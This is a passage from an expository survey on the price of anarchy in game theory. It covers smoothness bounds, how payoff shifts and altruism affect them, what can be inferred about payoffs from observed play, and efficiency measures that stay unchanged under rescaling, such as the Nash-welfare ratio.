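| None | 15 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 |
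| Add 1 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Subtract 1.9 | 9.3 | 0.3 | −5.7 | 31 |
| Add 1 if another player takes the long route | 18 | 6 | −2 | 3 |

The last change only adds to costs, but it adds more at the equilibrium than at the optimum. When the right side is negative here, no other choice of λ and μ can prove the bound, because the ratio is above 5/2. In a game with more slack, a shift might make the proof fail for one pair of parameters but still work for another pair that gives the same bound.

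### The prisoner's dilemma

For payoffs, the inequality points the other way. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the payoffs from the separate switches add up to at least λW(t) − μW(s), where W is social welfare. At an equilibrium this gives W(e) ≥ λW(o) − μW(e), so the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ)/λ. Valid utility games satisfy the condition with λ = 1 and μ = 1. In terms of differences, it is

the sum over players of [u_i(t_i, s_-i) − u_i(s)] ≥ λW(t) − (1 + μ)W(s).

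We compare the running example with the version that subtracts 2 from a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates. Let s be mutual defection and t mutual cooperation.

| | Original game | Subtract 2 if the opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two payoff changes | −2 | −2 |
| Welfare at (C,C) | 4 | 0 |
| Welfare at (D,D) | 2 | 2 |
| Smoothness condition | −2 ≥ 4λ − 2(1 + μ) | −2 ≥ −2(1 + μ) |
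| What it requires | μ is at least 2λ | μ is at least 0 |

In the original game, the bound is therefore at least (1 + 2λ)/λ = 2 + 1/λ. Setting μ = 2λ satisfies the condition for every other pair of profiles too, so we can prove a bound of 3 with λ = 1, 2.1 with λ = 10 and 2.01 with λ = 100. The bound approaches the true price of 2 but never reaches it. When λ and μ are large, the payoff differences hardly matter beside the welfare terms, so the proof establishes little more than that the highest welfare in the table, 4, is twice the lowest, which happens to be the welfare at the equilibrium.

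After the shift, each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy, so the payoffs from the separate switches add up to exactly W(t). This means λ = 1 and μ = 0 work, and the bound is 1. The proof uses the players' incentives, since the lowest welfare in the shifted table is 0 and the ratio of highest to lowest welfare would give no bound. The original game has the same incentives, but there the method cannot prove any bound below 2.

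### Keeping the objective separate

Smoothness arguments also work if the players' costs add up to more than the objective C, because C(e) is then at most that sum and the rest of the proof is unchanged. But Chandan and colleagues prove that if the sum exceeds C at every profile, the best bound from this method is always above the true price of anarchy. If the sum is below C at any profile, the method does not apply.

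Suppose the operator of the three-player network charges each player a fee of 1 but still counts only the original costs in the objective. At the bad equilibrium, the players' costs add up to 18 and the objective is 15. The proof starts by bounding the objective by the sum of the players' costs, so it is already loose by 3 before it uses any incentives. With a rebate of 1 instead, the players' costs add up to 12, which is less than the objective, so this first step fails. Neither payment changes the equilibria or the objective, so the true price of anarchy is 5/2 in both cases.

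Chandan and colleagues avoid this problem with a condition called generalized smoothness. Write J_i for player i's cost and C for an objective that someone has fixed separately. For every two profiles s and t, the condition is

the sum over players of [J_i(t_i, s_-i) − J_i(s)] + C(s) ≤ λC(t) + μC(s).

At an equilibrium, none of the differences is negative, so C(e) is at most the left side. The bound λ/(1 − μ) then follows as before. When the players' costs add up to C, the condition is the ordinary one. In the three-player game, comparing the bad equilibrium with the optimum gives 0 + 15 ≤ 10 + 5, with or without a fee or a rebate. If a regulator's objective in the prisoner's dilemma is fixed at the original totals of 4, 3, 3 and 2, the best provable bound approaches 2 for both versions of the payoffs.

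Ordinary smoothness gives its best bound when the players' costs add up to the objective, so a designer who chooses payoffs by comparing these bounds would favour such payoffs even where others have a lower price of anarchy. For a broad class of congestion games with tolls and rebates, Chandan and colleagues prove that the best generalized bound equals the highest price of anarchy in the class. A linear program calculates this value, and a modified version finds the tolls that minimise it.

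### Which changes leave the generalized bound alone?

Chandan and colleagues state, leaving the proof to the reader, that the generalized bound stays the same if we multiply all players' costs by one positive number γ and add a separate constant δ_i to each player's costs, while C stays fixed. The constants cancel in the cost differences. The factor γ multiplies every difference, but multiplying λ and 1 − μ by γ restores the inequality without changing their ratio. The amounts added in a payoff shift also cancel, even when they are not constant, so every payoff shift leaves the bound unchanged too.

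Using a different factor for each player can change the bound. Take the prisoner's dilemma with 2 subtracted, and fix W at its totals: 0 at (C,C), 1 at the unequal profiles and 2 at (D,D). The generalized bound is 1. Now triple player 1's payoffs without changing W. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium and still has the highest W, so the price of anarchy is 1. But two comparisons limit what we can prove:

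- From (C,C) to (C,D), only player 2 switches and gains 1. This requires 1 ≥ λ.
- From (D,C) to (C,D), player 1's separate switch loses 3 and player 2's gains 1. This requires −2 ≥ λ − (1 + μ), so 1 + μ is at least λ + 2.

The bound (1 + μ)/λ is therefore at least 1 + 2/λ, which is at least 3. Setting λ = 1 and μ = 2 satisfies every comparison, so the best bound is 3. The increase comes from requiring the inequality for every pair of profiles. If we compared each profile only with the optimum, a relaxation that Roughgarden allows for ordinary smoothness, λ = 1 and μ = 0 would still satisfy the inequality.

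| Change to players' costs, with C fixed | Price of anarchy | Generalized bound | Ordinary smoothness bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant for each player | Same | Same | May change |
| Any other payoff shift | Same | Same | May change |
| One positive factor for everyone | Same | Same | May change |
| A different positive factor for each player | Same | May change | May change |

Two later papers describe the result differently. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) correctly says that it allows a common factor and a separate constant for each player, and proposes a multiplicative condition that also allows separate factors. The earlier *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, by Shilov and colleagues, says that the generalized price is invariant to common affine transformations but not individual ones, which is right about the factors but too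 restrictive about the constants. Neither paper's description mentions that C must stay fixed. If we recalculate C as the sum of the shifted costs, the generalized condition becomes the ordinary one again, and even a constant can change the bound.

### Altruism as a payoff shift

Rahn and Schäfer, in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, study players who care about the total cost as well as their own. A player with altruism level α_i, between 0 and 1, acts to minimise

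(1 − α_i)C_i(s) + α_iC(s),

while the objective remains C. In a social contribution game, each player's own cost is the amount that their presence adds to the total:

C_i(s) = C(s) − C(∅_i, s_-i),

where ∅_i means that player i does not take part. Rahn and Schäfer prove that in these games the best smoothness bound is the same at every level of altruism.

In a social contribution game, altruism is a payoff shift. An altruistic player i has cost C_i(s) + α_i[C(s) − C_i(s)], and the expression in brackets equals C(∅_i, s_-i), which does not depend on player i's strategy. Altruism therefore doesn't change the equilibria or, since the objective is fixed, the true price of anarchy. The same is true when α_i is negative, meaning that player i wants to harm the group.

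The two sensors with marginal-contribution payoffs, choosing between target A, worth 5, and target B, worth 4, play the payoff version of such a game. If both watch A, each gets 0 and W is 5, so a sensor with altruism level 1/2 values the outcome at 2.5. If one moves to B, it gets 4 and W rises to 9, so it values the new outcome at 6.5. It gains 4 by moving, the same as without altruism. At level 1, the game becomes the common-interest game.

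The best smoothness bound stays the same under the shift partly because of how Rahn and Schäfer define smoothness for altruistic players. The altruistic part of a player's cost appears in their condition only as a difference between its values at two profiles, so the shift cancels. Ordinary smoothness applied to the sensors' altruistic payoffs would not work, because at level 1/2 those payoffs add up to 13.5 when the sensors split, while W is 9.

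In most congestion games, altruism is not a payoff shift, because a player's choice of route affects other players' delays. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, report that if all players have altruism level α and delays are linear, the highest price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for fully altruistic ones. They explain that an altruistic player may refuse to switch routes when switching would help them but hurt others, so some bad outcomes become stable.

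The shift argument also fails when players care about particular friends, because one friend's cost can depend on a player's strategy even if the bracketed expression does not. For congestion games with linear costs and arbitrary friendships, Rahn and Schäfer obtain a bound of 17/3 (about 5.67), which cannot be improved.

An unchanged bound does not always mean unchanged incentives, however. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound of 2 for valid utility games holds at every level of altruism, and these games include many in which altruism changes what players do. Take the two sensors that share the value of a target equally, with targets worth 5 and 2. When both watch the first target, a selfish sensor loses 0.5 by moving to the second, but its move raises W by 2. With altruism level α, the gain from moving is

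(1 − α)(−0.5) + 2α = 2.5α − 0.5,

which is positive when α is above 0.2. Below that level, both sensors watch the first target in the only equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 7/5 = 1.4. Above it, they split in every pure equilibrium, and the price for pure equilibria is 1.

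## Deciding whether two shifted games describe the same situation

In the prisoner's dilemma, subtracting 2 from each player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates makes mutual defection efficient without changing how anyone plays. If the original and shifted tables express the same preferences, the equilibrium seemed inefficient only because of how the payoffs were written. If the tables describe people who want different things, mutual defection can be inefficient for the people in the first table and efficient for those in the second.

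### New descriptions and new preferences

Payoffs usually get their meaning from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theory starts from a person's preferences over lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. If these preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions, there is a payoff function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the person does. Shilov and colleagues stress that this function is unique only up to the choice of unit and zero. If u_i represents player i's preferences, so does α_i u_i + c_i for any positive α_i and any constant c_i, and each player can have a different α_i and c_i. A constant shift or a rescaling can therefore be a new description of the same preferences, though it can also reflect a real change, as when someone gives every player an extra 1 whatever happens.

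An opponent-dependent shift changes how much a player wants the others to act one way rather than another. Subtracting 2 when the opponent cooperates reversed each player's preference between (C,C) and (D,D). A smaller shift that keeps the order of all four profiles can still change preferences over lotteries. Suppose we subtract only 0.5 and offer player 1 a choice between (C,C) for certain and a lottery that gives (D,C) with probability p and (C,D) otherwise. In the original game, player 1 is indifferent when 3p = 2, so p is 2/3. After the shift, player 1 is indifferent when 2.5p = 1.5, so p is 0.6. Constant shifts and rescalings would have left p at 2/3.

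If player i's own strategy affects player i's payoff, a shift d_i(s_-i) that varies with the other players' strategies changes player i's preferences over outcomes. For the preferences to stay the same, u_i + d_i(s_-i) would have to equal α_i u_i + c_i at every profile, so (α_i − 1)u_i would depend only on the other players' strategies. That requires either that α_i is 1 and the shift is constant, or that player i's own strategy never affects u_i.

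No player in the game chooses between these lotteries, because that choice would also determine what player 2 does. Expected-utility theory uses more choices than the game offers to set payoffs, so people with different preferences can play identically.

### Which welfare comparisons remain?

Expected-utility theory measures each player's payoffs in a separate unit, so it provides no way to add payoffs across players. Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers studied which welfare judgments are possible under different assumptions about how payoffs can be compared between players. They list the changes of unit and zero that carry no information, then keep only the welfare functions that rank outcomes the same way under all of those changes. Shilov and colleagues apply this method to the price of anarchy.

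| What we can compare between players | Changes the ranking must ignore | Welfare functions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cardinal non-comparability) | A separate unit and zero for each player | Only those that follow one player's preferences |
| Gains and losses (cardinal unit comparability) | A common unit, but a separate zero for each player | Weighted sums of payoffs |
| Gains, losses and levels (cardinal full comparability) | A common unit and a common zero | Weighted sums, the payoff of the worst-off player, and some others |

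The first row is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Like the second row, it assumes that the ranking respects unanimous preferences and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on their payoffs. Shilov and colleagues relax the last condition by measuring each player's gain over a reference outcome. This allows more welfare functions, including Nash welfare, which is the product of the gains.

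The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between the last two rows. If we add 10 to all of player 1's payoffs, every total rises by 10, so (C,C) still has the highest sum. But player 2 is now worse off than player 1 in every outcome and does best at (C,D), so (C,D) replaces (C,C) as the best outcome for the worst-off player. A planner who wants to help the worst-off player therefore needs to know how the zero points of the players' payoff scales compare, while one who maximises the sum needs only a common unit.

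Adding the same constant to everyone's payoffs changes the price of anarchy, so even full comparability does not determine its value. That also requires a meaningful zero for total welfare, which no row of the table provides.

No row includes opponent-dependent shifts, and we could not add them. In the original prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer (C,C) to (D,D), but if we subtract 2 from each player's payoff when the opponent cooperates, both prefer (D,D). A welfare ranking unaffected by this shift would order the two profiles the same way in both games, so it would contradict both players' preference in at least one of them.

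Shilov and colleagues argue that if behaviour stays the same, informational and modelling ambiguities should not affect a measure of efficiency. Informational ambiguity concerns what we know about preferences, such as how one player's unit compares with another's. Modelling ambiguity comes from deliberate choices, such as whether to count delays outside the network. Either can justify ignoring a change of unit or zero, but unchanged behaviour alone does not justify ignoring a change in how much people want others to cooperate.

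*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) later examined this approach critically. Even if we can compare both gains and levels, the remaining welfare functions cannot reflect a range of concerns about how welfare is distributed.

### Do ratios have any game-theoretic meaning?

Piliouras and colleagues argue that the price of anarchy depends on payoff shifts, which have no effect on the players' behaviour. Under replicator dynamics, for example, a shift adds the same expected amount to the cost of every strategy and to the player's average cost, so it cancels at every moment and leaves the whole path of learning and the equilibria unchanged. Someone who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which of the shifted games produced it. Piliouras and colleagues call this freedom to shift payoffs a "gauge degree of freedom", a term from physics for a part of a description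 that can change without any observable effect. They conclude that even a finite bound on the average price of anarchy has "no inherent game-theoretic or dynamical meaning".

One reply is that welfare concerns what happens to people as well as what they choose. Suppose two factories decide whether to discharge waste into a river, and a village downstream can do nothing about it. The village has only one strategy, so it has no pairwise comparisons, and any two payoff functions for it differ by a payoff shift. If payoff shifts were meaningless, our assessment would be the same whether or not the waste poisoned the village. The argument of Piliouras and colleagues therefore shows that we cannot derive efficiency from incentives, but not that efficiency is meaningless.

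Their own alternative, which compares each player's cost with the player's security level, has the same difficulty. Constant shifts cancel when we take the difference between the two, but shifts that depend on the opponents' actions do not. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1, and mutual cooperation gives each player 1 more than that. If we subtract 2 from a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates, each player can still guarantee 1, but mutual cooperation gives each player 1 less than that.

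Another reply is that some costs have a natural zero. A stopwatch measures a driver's whole trip, including the delay that other drivers cause, so it fixes both the constant and the part of the cost that depends on other drivers. A natural zero can therefore justify a price of anarchy calculated for one measured network, but not the general bound of 5/2. Piliouras and colleagues showed that this bound fails for some positive, increasing affine costs.

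A natural zero also does not settle what to measure. Shilov and colleagues note that comfort, crowding and perceived safety are hard to quantify, and that errors in recorded walking or waiting times can add arbitrary offsets. Transport planners often convert time into money using each traveller's value of time, but this can change which outcome is best. Suppose a new traffic light saves 10 minutes for a driver who values time at 60 an hour, and delays a driver who values it at 12 an hour by 30 minutes. In money, the first driver gains 10 and the second loses 6, a net gain of 4. In time, they lose a total of 20 minutes. Minutes and money both have a natural zero, but the results differ because the two measures give different weights to each driver's time.

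The price of anarchy is therefore meaningful when it compares totals of something that has a natural zero and that we have reason to care about, such as hours spent in traffic. But the objection of Piliouras and colleagues succeeds when the price of anarchy is calculated from payoffs inferred only from behaviour.

### What a single equilibrium reveals

Inverse game theory infers payoffs from play. When the players act over many periods, it is called multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers can infer very little from a single equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a game in which everyone always gets 0 is compatible with any equilibrium. So is a game in which everyone always gets 1, and its price of anarchy is 1, so observing an equilibrium cannot by itself prove inefficiency.

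Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a stag hunt. If both players hunt stag, an observer learns only that hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare against someone who hunts stag. All of the following games fit, though they are very different:

| | (S,S) | (S,H) | (H,S) | (H,H) | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
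| Coordination game | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | (S,S) and (H,H) |
| Stag always better | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | (S,S) |
| Both hunting hare is a disaster | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 | (S,S), (S,H) and (H,S) |

A mixed equilibrium narrows down the possible games more than a pure one, since players who mix must be indifferent among the strategies they use, but many games still fit it. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in a typical game with N players, each of whom has m strategies (at least three) and uses all of them in equilibrium, the same equilibrium fits at least 2^(Nm) games, no two of which differ only by shifts and rescalings. For two players with three strategies each, that is at least 64 games.

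Barbara and colleagues estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed play, rather than picking one game from it. Even this can be impossible with finite data. In an exact equilibrium, a player who uses a strategy only once in a million rounds must be indifferent between it and the other strategies they use, while a player who never uses it may strictly prefer another. No sample of realistic size can distinguish these two players, yet very different sets of payoffs fit them. Barbara and colleagues obtain guarantees by assuming a minimum probability for every strategy in use, or by allowing players to be slightly suboptimal. With a minimum of 1%, for example, an observer needs 299 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing a given strategy at least once. Even a perfect estimate of the set would include the game in which everyone always gets 0.

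### What more play can reveal

Players who make mistakes reveal more about their incentives. In the logit model, a player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to exp(η × expected payoff), where a higher η means fewer mistakes. The logarithm of the ratio between two strategies' probabilities is therefore η times the difference in their expected payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting, so with η = 1 each defects with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. This probability is the same in every shifted version of the game. An observer who does not know η cannot even determine the size of the gain, because a gain of 2 with η = 1/2 also gives 73%.

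The expected payoffs are also averages over what the opponent does. Freihaut and Ramponi show how much this leaves open in the coordination game from the table, with η = 0.5 for player 1 and η = 1 for player 2. Player 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and player 2 does so 89% of the time. Suppose an observer knows both values of η and knows that the payoffs are symmetric. Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the other hunts hare. The observed frequencies then give two equations:

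0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22)/0.5 ≈ 2.53
0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.09

The solution, x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, gives the correct pairwise comparisons. If we add 4 to each player's payoff whenever the other hunts hare, x and y stay the same, and so does the observed play. Total welfare stays at 6 at (S,S) but rises from 2 to 10 at (H,H), so an observer who knows the players' incentives exactly still cannot tell which equilibrium has higher total welfare.

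Without symmetry, an observer needs to see how a player responds to different behaviour by the others. Suppose a follower gets 1 for matching a leader's choice of A or B and 0 otherwise. If the leader plays A and B equally often, the follower expects 1/2 from either choice, as would a follower who wanted to avoid matching. An observer can tell these followers apart only if the leader favours A or B. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games the leader cannot learn enough from any single fixed strategy to choose a good one later, even with unlimited data. They propose an algorithm that selects the leader's strategies for the information they provide. With this algorithm, the leader's loss from not knowing the follower's payoffs shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve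 on this dependence on K.

Experiments of this kind can reveal every pairwise comparison but never a payoff shift, because the shift cancels out no matter which mixture the leader uses. This is harmless in one of Bergerault and colleagues' applications, where rangers need to predict how poachers will respond to patrols, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how well off the followers are.

Economists can sometimes use natural variation instead of experiments. Bajari, Hong and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions*, study firms that decide whether to enter a market. Suppose entering earns a firm 4 if its rival stays out and 1 if the rival enters. If the rival enters with probability p, the expected gain from entry is 4 − 3p. The rival's productivity affects the firm's profit only through p, so markets with different rivals have different values of p.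 Expected gains of 3.4 at p = 0.2 and 1.6 at p = 0.8 are enough to calculate both the 4 and the 1.

Some results go further and recover payoffs up to a constant by assuming the game is zero-sum. Freihaut and Ramponi do this for games in which each payoff is a sum of one term for each player's action. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the payoffs of noisy players in zero-sum games, assuming payoffs are linear in known features. When player 2 changes action in a zero-sum game, player 1 gains exactly what player 2 loses, so player 2's incentives reveal the part of player 1's payoff that player 1's own play cannot. But the zero-sum assumption already implies that every outcome has the same total welfare, so this method cannot test a claim about inefficiency.

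### Evidence from outside the game

Bajari and colleagues need one more assumption to get from pairwise comparisons to payoffs. They set the payoff of staying out of the market to zero whatever the rivals do. This is reasonable for a firm with no other business, but suppose that each of two firms also sells in a neighbouring town, where it loses 3 if its rival enters the new market. The loss is a payoff shift, so entry decisions stay the same:

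| | Both enter | Only one enters | Neither enters | Welfare gap when both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit if staying out always pays 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total profit with the loss of 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Entering is always better than staying out, so both firms enter in equilibrium. We can tell which row is right from the firms' accounts for the neighbouring town, but not from data on entry.

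*Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) shows that the usual data on entry and exit also cannot separate a firm's entry cost, its fixed cost in each period, and the scrap value it gets on leaving. Suppose a payment one year from now is worth 95% as much as one today, and that the entry cost and scrap value both rise by 100 while the yearly fixed cost falls by 5. A new firm pays 100 more to enter, but the lower fixed costs and higher scrap value are together worth exactly 100, whenever it leaves. An existing firm is better off by 100 whether it stays or leaves. No decision changes, but existing firms are worth more, so the prices at which owners sell their firms can be used to tell the two cases apart.

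Researchers often handle this problem by setting the scrap value to zero. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki find that this is harmless when predicting how firms respond to a known additional cost or subsidy. But arbitrarily choosing zero can give the wrong sign when predicting the effect of a change in how land prices evolve, which may affect all three amounts. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, similarly stress that some predictions are possible even when the payoffs remain unknown.

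In the prisoner's dilemma, asking what players would pay to change each other's behaviour is more informative than asking what they would pay to take part. Willingness to take part shows how a game's expected result compares with staying out, but mutual defection gives each player 1 both before and after we subtract 2 for the opponent's cooperation, so players would pay the same to join either game. Before the shift, a player who intends to defect gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so would pay up to 2 for the other to cooperate. After the shift, the player gets 1 either way and would pay nothing. The two offers differ by 2, which is the size of the shift. If payoffs are not in money, a researcher still has to decide how to compare different players' offers.

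Imprecise evidence of this kind can still limit the possible welfare gap. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's cooperation at between 1.5 and 2.5, and each is known to receive 1 at mutual defection, total welfare at mutual cooperation is between 3 and 5. The welfare gap is then between 1 and 3, and the price of anarchy is between 1.5 and 2.5. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops methods for calculating such intervals in models of decisions over time, including intervals for a policy's average effect on welfare.

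## Choosing a measure of efficiency

Evidence about payoff levels is often incomplete, so several researchers have proposed measures of efficiency that need less of it. Each is meant to stay the same when payoffs change in ways that carry no information. We can test these proposals against four changes:

- adding a constant to each player's payoffs, possibly a different one for each player
- multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive factor
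- multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive factor of their own
- adding an amount that depends on what the other players do.

Common and individual factors need separate tests. Piliouras and colleagues point out that both leave the equilibria unchanged, but only a common factor also preserves the path players follow under replicator dynamics.

### Savings over a reservation cost

The Invariant Price of Anarchy, which Shilov and colleagues proposed in December 2025, replaces each player's cost with a saving. Each player has a reservation cost, at which they would rather not take part. Their saving at a profile is the reservation cost minus the cost they actually bear. The measure is the highest welfare at any profile divided by welfare at the worst pure equilibrium, where welfare combines the savings in one of three ways:

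- The sum version adds them.
- The Nash version multiplies them.
- The worst-off version takes the smallest.

If all the savings have a common unit, these are three cases of one formula. For a parameter ρ of at least 0 other than 1, welfare is the sum over players of

(saving)^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

Setting ρ to 0 gives the sum. As ρ approaches 1, the ranking of outcomes approaches the Nash version's, and as ρ grows without limit, it approaches the worst-off version's. A higher ρ therefore means the planner cares more about inequality.

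Constants added to the costs cancel if we also add them to the reservation costs. Take Pigou's two roads, where every driver needs an hour in equilibrium and the lowest possible average is 45 minutes. Suppose a one-hour access road leads to them, and drivers would give up the trip if it took 3 hours. They save 1 hour in equilibrium and 1.25 hours on average at the optimum, so the sum version is 1.25. A modeller who leaves out the access road must also lower the reservation cost to 2 hours, which gives 1.25 again. Leaving out the road would raise the ordinary price of anarchy from 1.14 to 1.33.

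The measure still depends on the reservation cost itself. For Pigou's network without the access road:

| Reservation cost | Sum version | Nash version | Worst-off version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 hours | 3.5 | 2.66 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1 |
| 5 hours | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1 |

The Nash column uses the geometric mean of the drivers' savings. The worst-off version is always 1 because no split of the traffic gets every driver there in less than an hour. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes an hour if everyone uses it. The other two versions approach 1 as the reservation cost grows, although the drivers lose the same 15 minutes on average in every row.

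A reservation cost has a clearer meaning than an arbitrary zero, and a researcher could try to measure it by observing when people stop travelling. But this is difficult for trips that people have to make. In their traffic model, Shilov and colleagues assume that travellers have no convenient alternative and therefore have large reservation costs. The ratios are then close to 1, and how close depends on the reservation cost the modeller chose.

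### Two studies of tolls

Shilov and colleagues first compare the three versions on a small network with three links and two travellers. One traveller cares more about time, and the other more about distance and money. Only the second link gets slower as traffic increases, and the planner can charge a toll of 4 to use it.

| Version | No toll | Toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Nash | 1.134 | 1.057 |
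| Worst-off | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll looks harmful under the sum version, helpful under the Nash version and irrelevant under the worst-off version.

The larger study uses a simplified road network of Zurich with 188 nodes, 525 edges and 14,178 trips from a one-day simulation. Business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers value time differently, and each traveller picks the route with the lowest combined cost of time and tolls. As the toll per kilometre rises, the price of anarchy tends to rise and then fall. Efficiency is lowest at a toll of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ Swiss francs per kilometre under the sum version and about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ under the worst-off version. Raising the toll from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ francs improves efficiency substantially under the sum version but not under the other two. Under the worst-off version, none of the tolls in the range studied is more efficient than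 having no toll.

Even 6 × 10⁻⁴ francs per kilometre adds less than one hundredth of a franc to a 10-kilometre trip. These tolls are tiny, so although the study shows that the version matters, it is a poor guide to what Zurich should charge.

Shilov and colleagues count tolls as a cost to travellers and recalculate the optimum for each toll, so a lower ratio does not mean that travellers are better off. In Pigou's network with a reservation cost of 2 hours, drivers save 1 hour in equilibrium with or without the earlier toll on the narrow road, which is equivalent to 30 minutes of travel. But with the toll, the best assignment puts only a quarter of the drivers on the narrow road, for an average saving of 1.0625 hours. The sum version falls from 1.25 to 1.06 because the toll makes the optimum worse.

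### Multiplying surpluses

Of the three versions, only the Nash version is also unaffected by rescaling each player's surplus separately. Doubling one player's surplus everywhere doubles the product at every profile, so the ratio of two products stays the same. This matters when we cannot compare the players' payoff units.

In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, the sequel from June 2026, Shilov and colleagues give an example in which tripling player 1's payoffs moves the usual price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8, while the Nash ratio stays at 9/4. The running prisoner's dilemma produces the same figures if we measure each player's payoff as a surplus over −1:

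| | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) | Ratio of sums | Ratio of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surpluses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 6/4 = 3/2 | 9/4 |
| Player 1's tripled | 9, 3 | 3, 4 | 12, 1 | 6, 2 | 13/8 | 27/12 = 9/4 |

The ratio of plain products grows with the number of players. If everyone's surplus is 1.5 times as high at the optimum as in equilibrium, the ratio is 2.25 for two players and about 58 for ten. The formal definition in the sequel avoids this by giving the players positive weights w_i that sum to 1. Nash welfare is then

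W(s) = π_1(s)^w_1 × ... × π_n(s)^w_n,

where π_i(s) is player i's surplus over a baseline outcome and must be positive. With equal weights, W is the geometric mean of the surpluses, and the ratio in the dilemma is 3/2.

Ordinary smoothness proofs add up payoffs, so individual factors can change the bounds they give. The sequel therefore introduces a condition based on products. A game is (Λ, λ)-multiplicatively smooth, for some Λ of at least 1 and some λ above 0 and at most 1, if every two profiles s and t satisfy

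π_1(t_1, s_-1)^w_1 × ... × π_n(t_n, s_-n)^w_n ≥ (1/Λ) × W(t)^λ × W(s)^(1 − λ).

The left side combines the surplus each player would get by switching alone to their part of t. Scaling a player's surpluses has the same effect on both sides, because the exponents λ and 1 − λ sum to 1.

To get a bound, let e be a pure equilibrium and o a profile with the highest Nash welfare. No player gains by switching alone from e to their part of o, so the left side is at most W(e). This gives

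W(e) ≥ (1/Λ) × W(o)^λ × W(e)^(1 − λ),

and rearranging shows that W(o)/W(e) is at most Λ^(1/λ). If λ is 1, the bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria, provided that we first average each player's surplus and then combine the averages. The order makes a difference. If a coin toss decides which of two players gets 3 and which gets 1, each expects 2, so Nash welfare with equal weights is 2. Combining the surpluses first would give √3, or about 1.73, whichever way the coin falls.

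### A bound of 2^p

Shilov and colleagues apply the method to games in which each player chooses one resource and receives a payoff that falls as more players choose the same resource. When x players choose a resource, each receives a sum of terms a/x^d, where every coefficient a is nonnegative and every exponent d is at most p. They prove that the price of anarchy for Nash welfare in these games is at most 2^p.

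The proof is short when all players count equally. Suppose k players use a resource at s and o players use it at t.

- A player who switches alone to this resource shares it with at most k others, so it has at most k + o users.
- This is 1 + k/o times as many users as at t. The player therefore gets at least their payoff at t divided by (1 + k/o)^p.
- Take the geometric mean over all n players. It is at least W(t) divided by the p-th power of the geometric mean of the factors 1 + k/o.
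- A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. In the average, the o players who use a resource at t each contribute k/o, which adds up to k. Summing k over the resources gives at most n, so the average factor is at most 2.

The game is therefore (2^p, 1)-multiplicatively smooth.

For example, suppose again that two sensors share a target's value equally and the targets are worth 5 and 2. Each of x sensors watching a target worth v gets v/x, so p is 1 and the bound is 2. In equilibrium both sensors watch the first target and get 2.5 each, whereas if they split up they would get 5 and 2. The geometric mean of their payoffs is 2.5 in equilibrium and √10 ≈ 3.16 when they split up, so the actual ratio is about 1.26.

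A payoff shift that depends on the opponent's action can change both the Nash welfare ratio and its smoothness bound, because a fixed reference payoff can cancel a constant but not an amount that varies with the opponent's action. In the dilemma with a reference payoff of −1, the Nash ratio with equal weights is 1.5. It becomes 5.5 if we add 8 when the opponent cooperates, and 1 if we subtract 2 instead. Subtracting 2 also lowers the best bound from multiplicative smoothness from 3 to 1.

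### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer measure something different, namely how much players would have to care about total welfare before the best outcome became stable. They add α times social welfare to every player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α, from 0 upwards, for which some profile with the highest social welfare is a pure equilibrium. (In some infinite games, the level is a limit that no α attains.)

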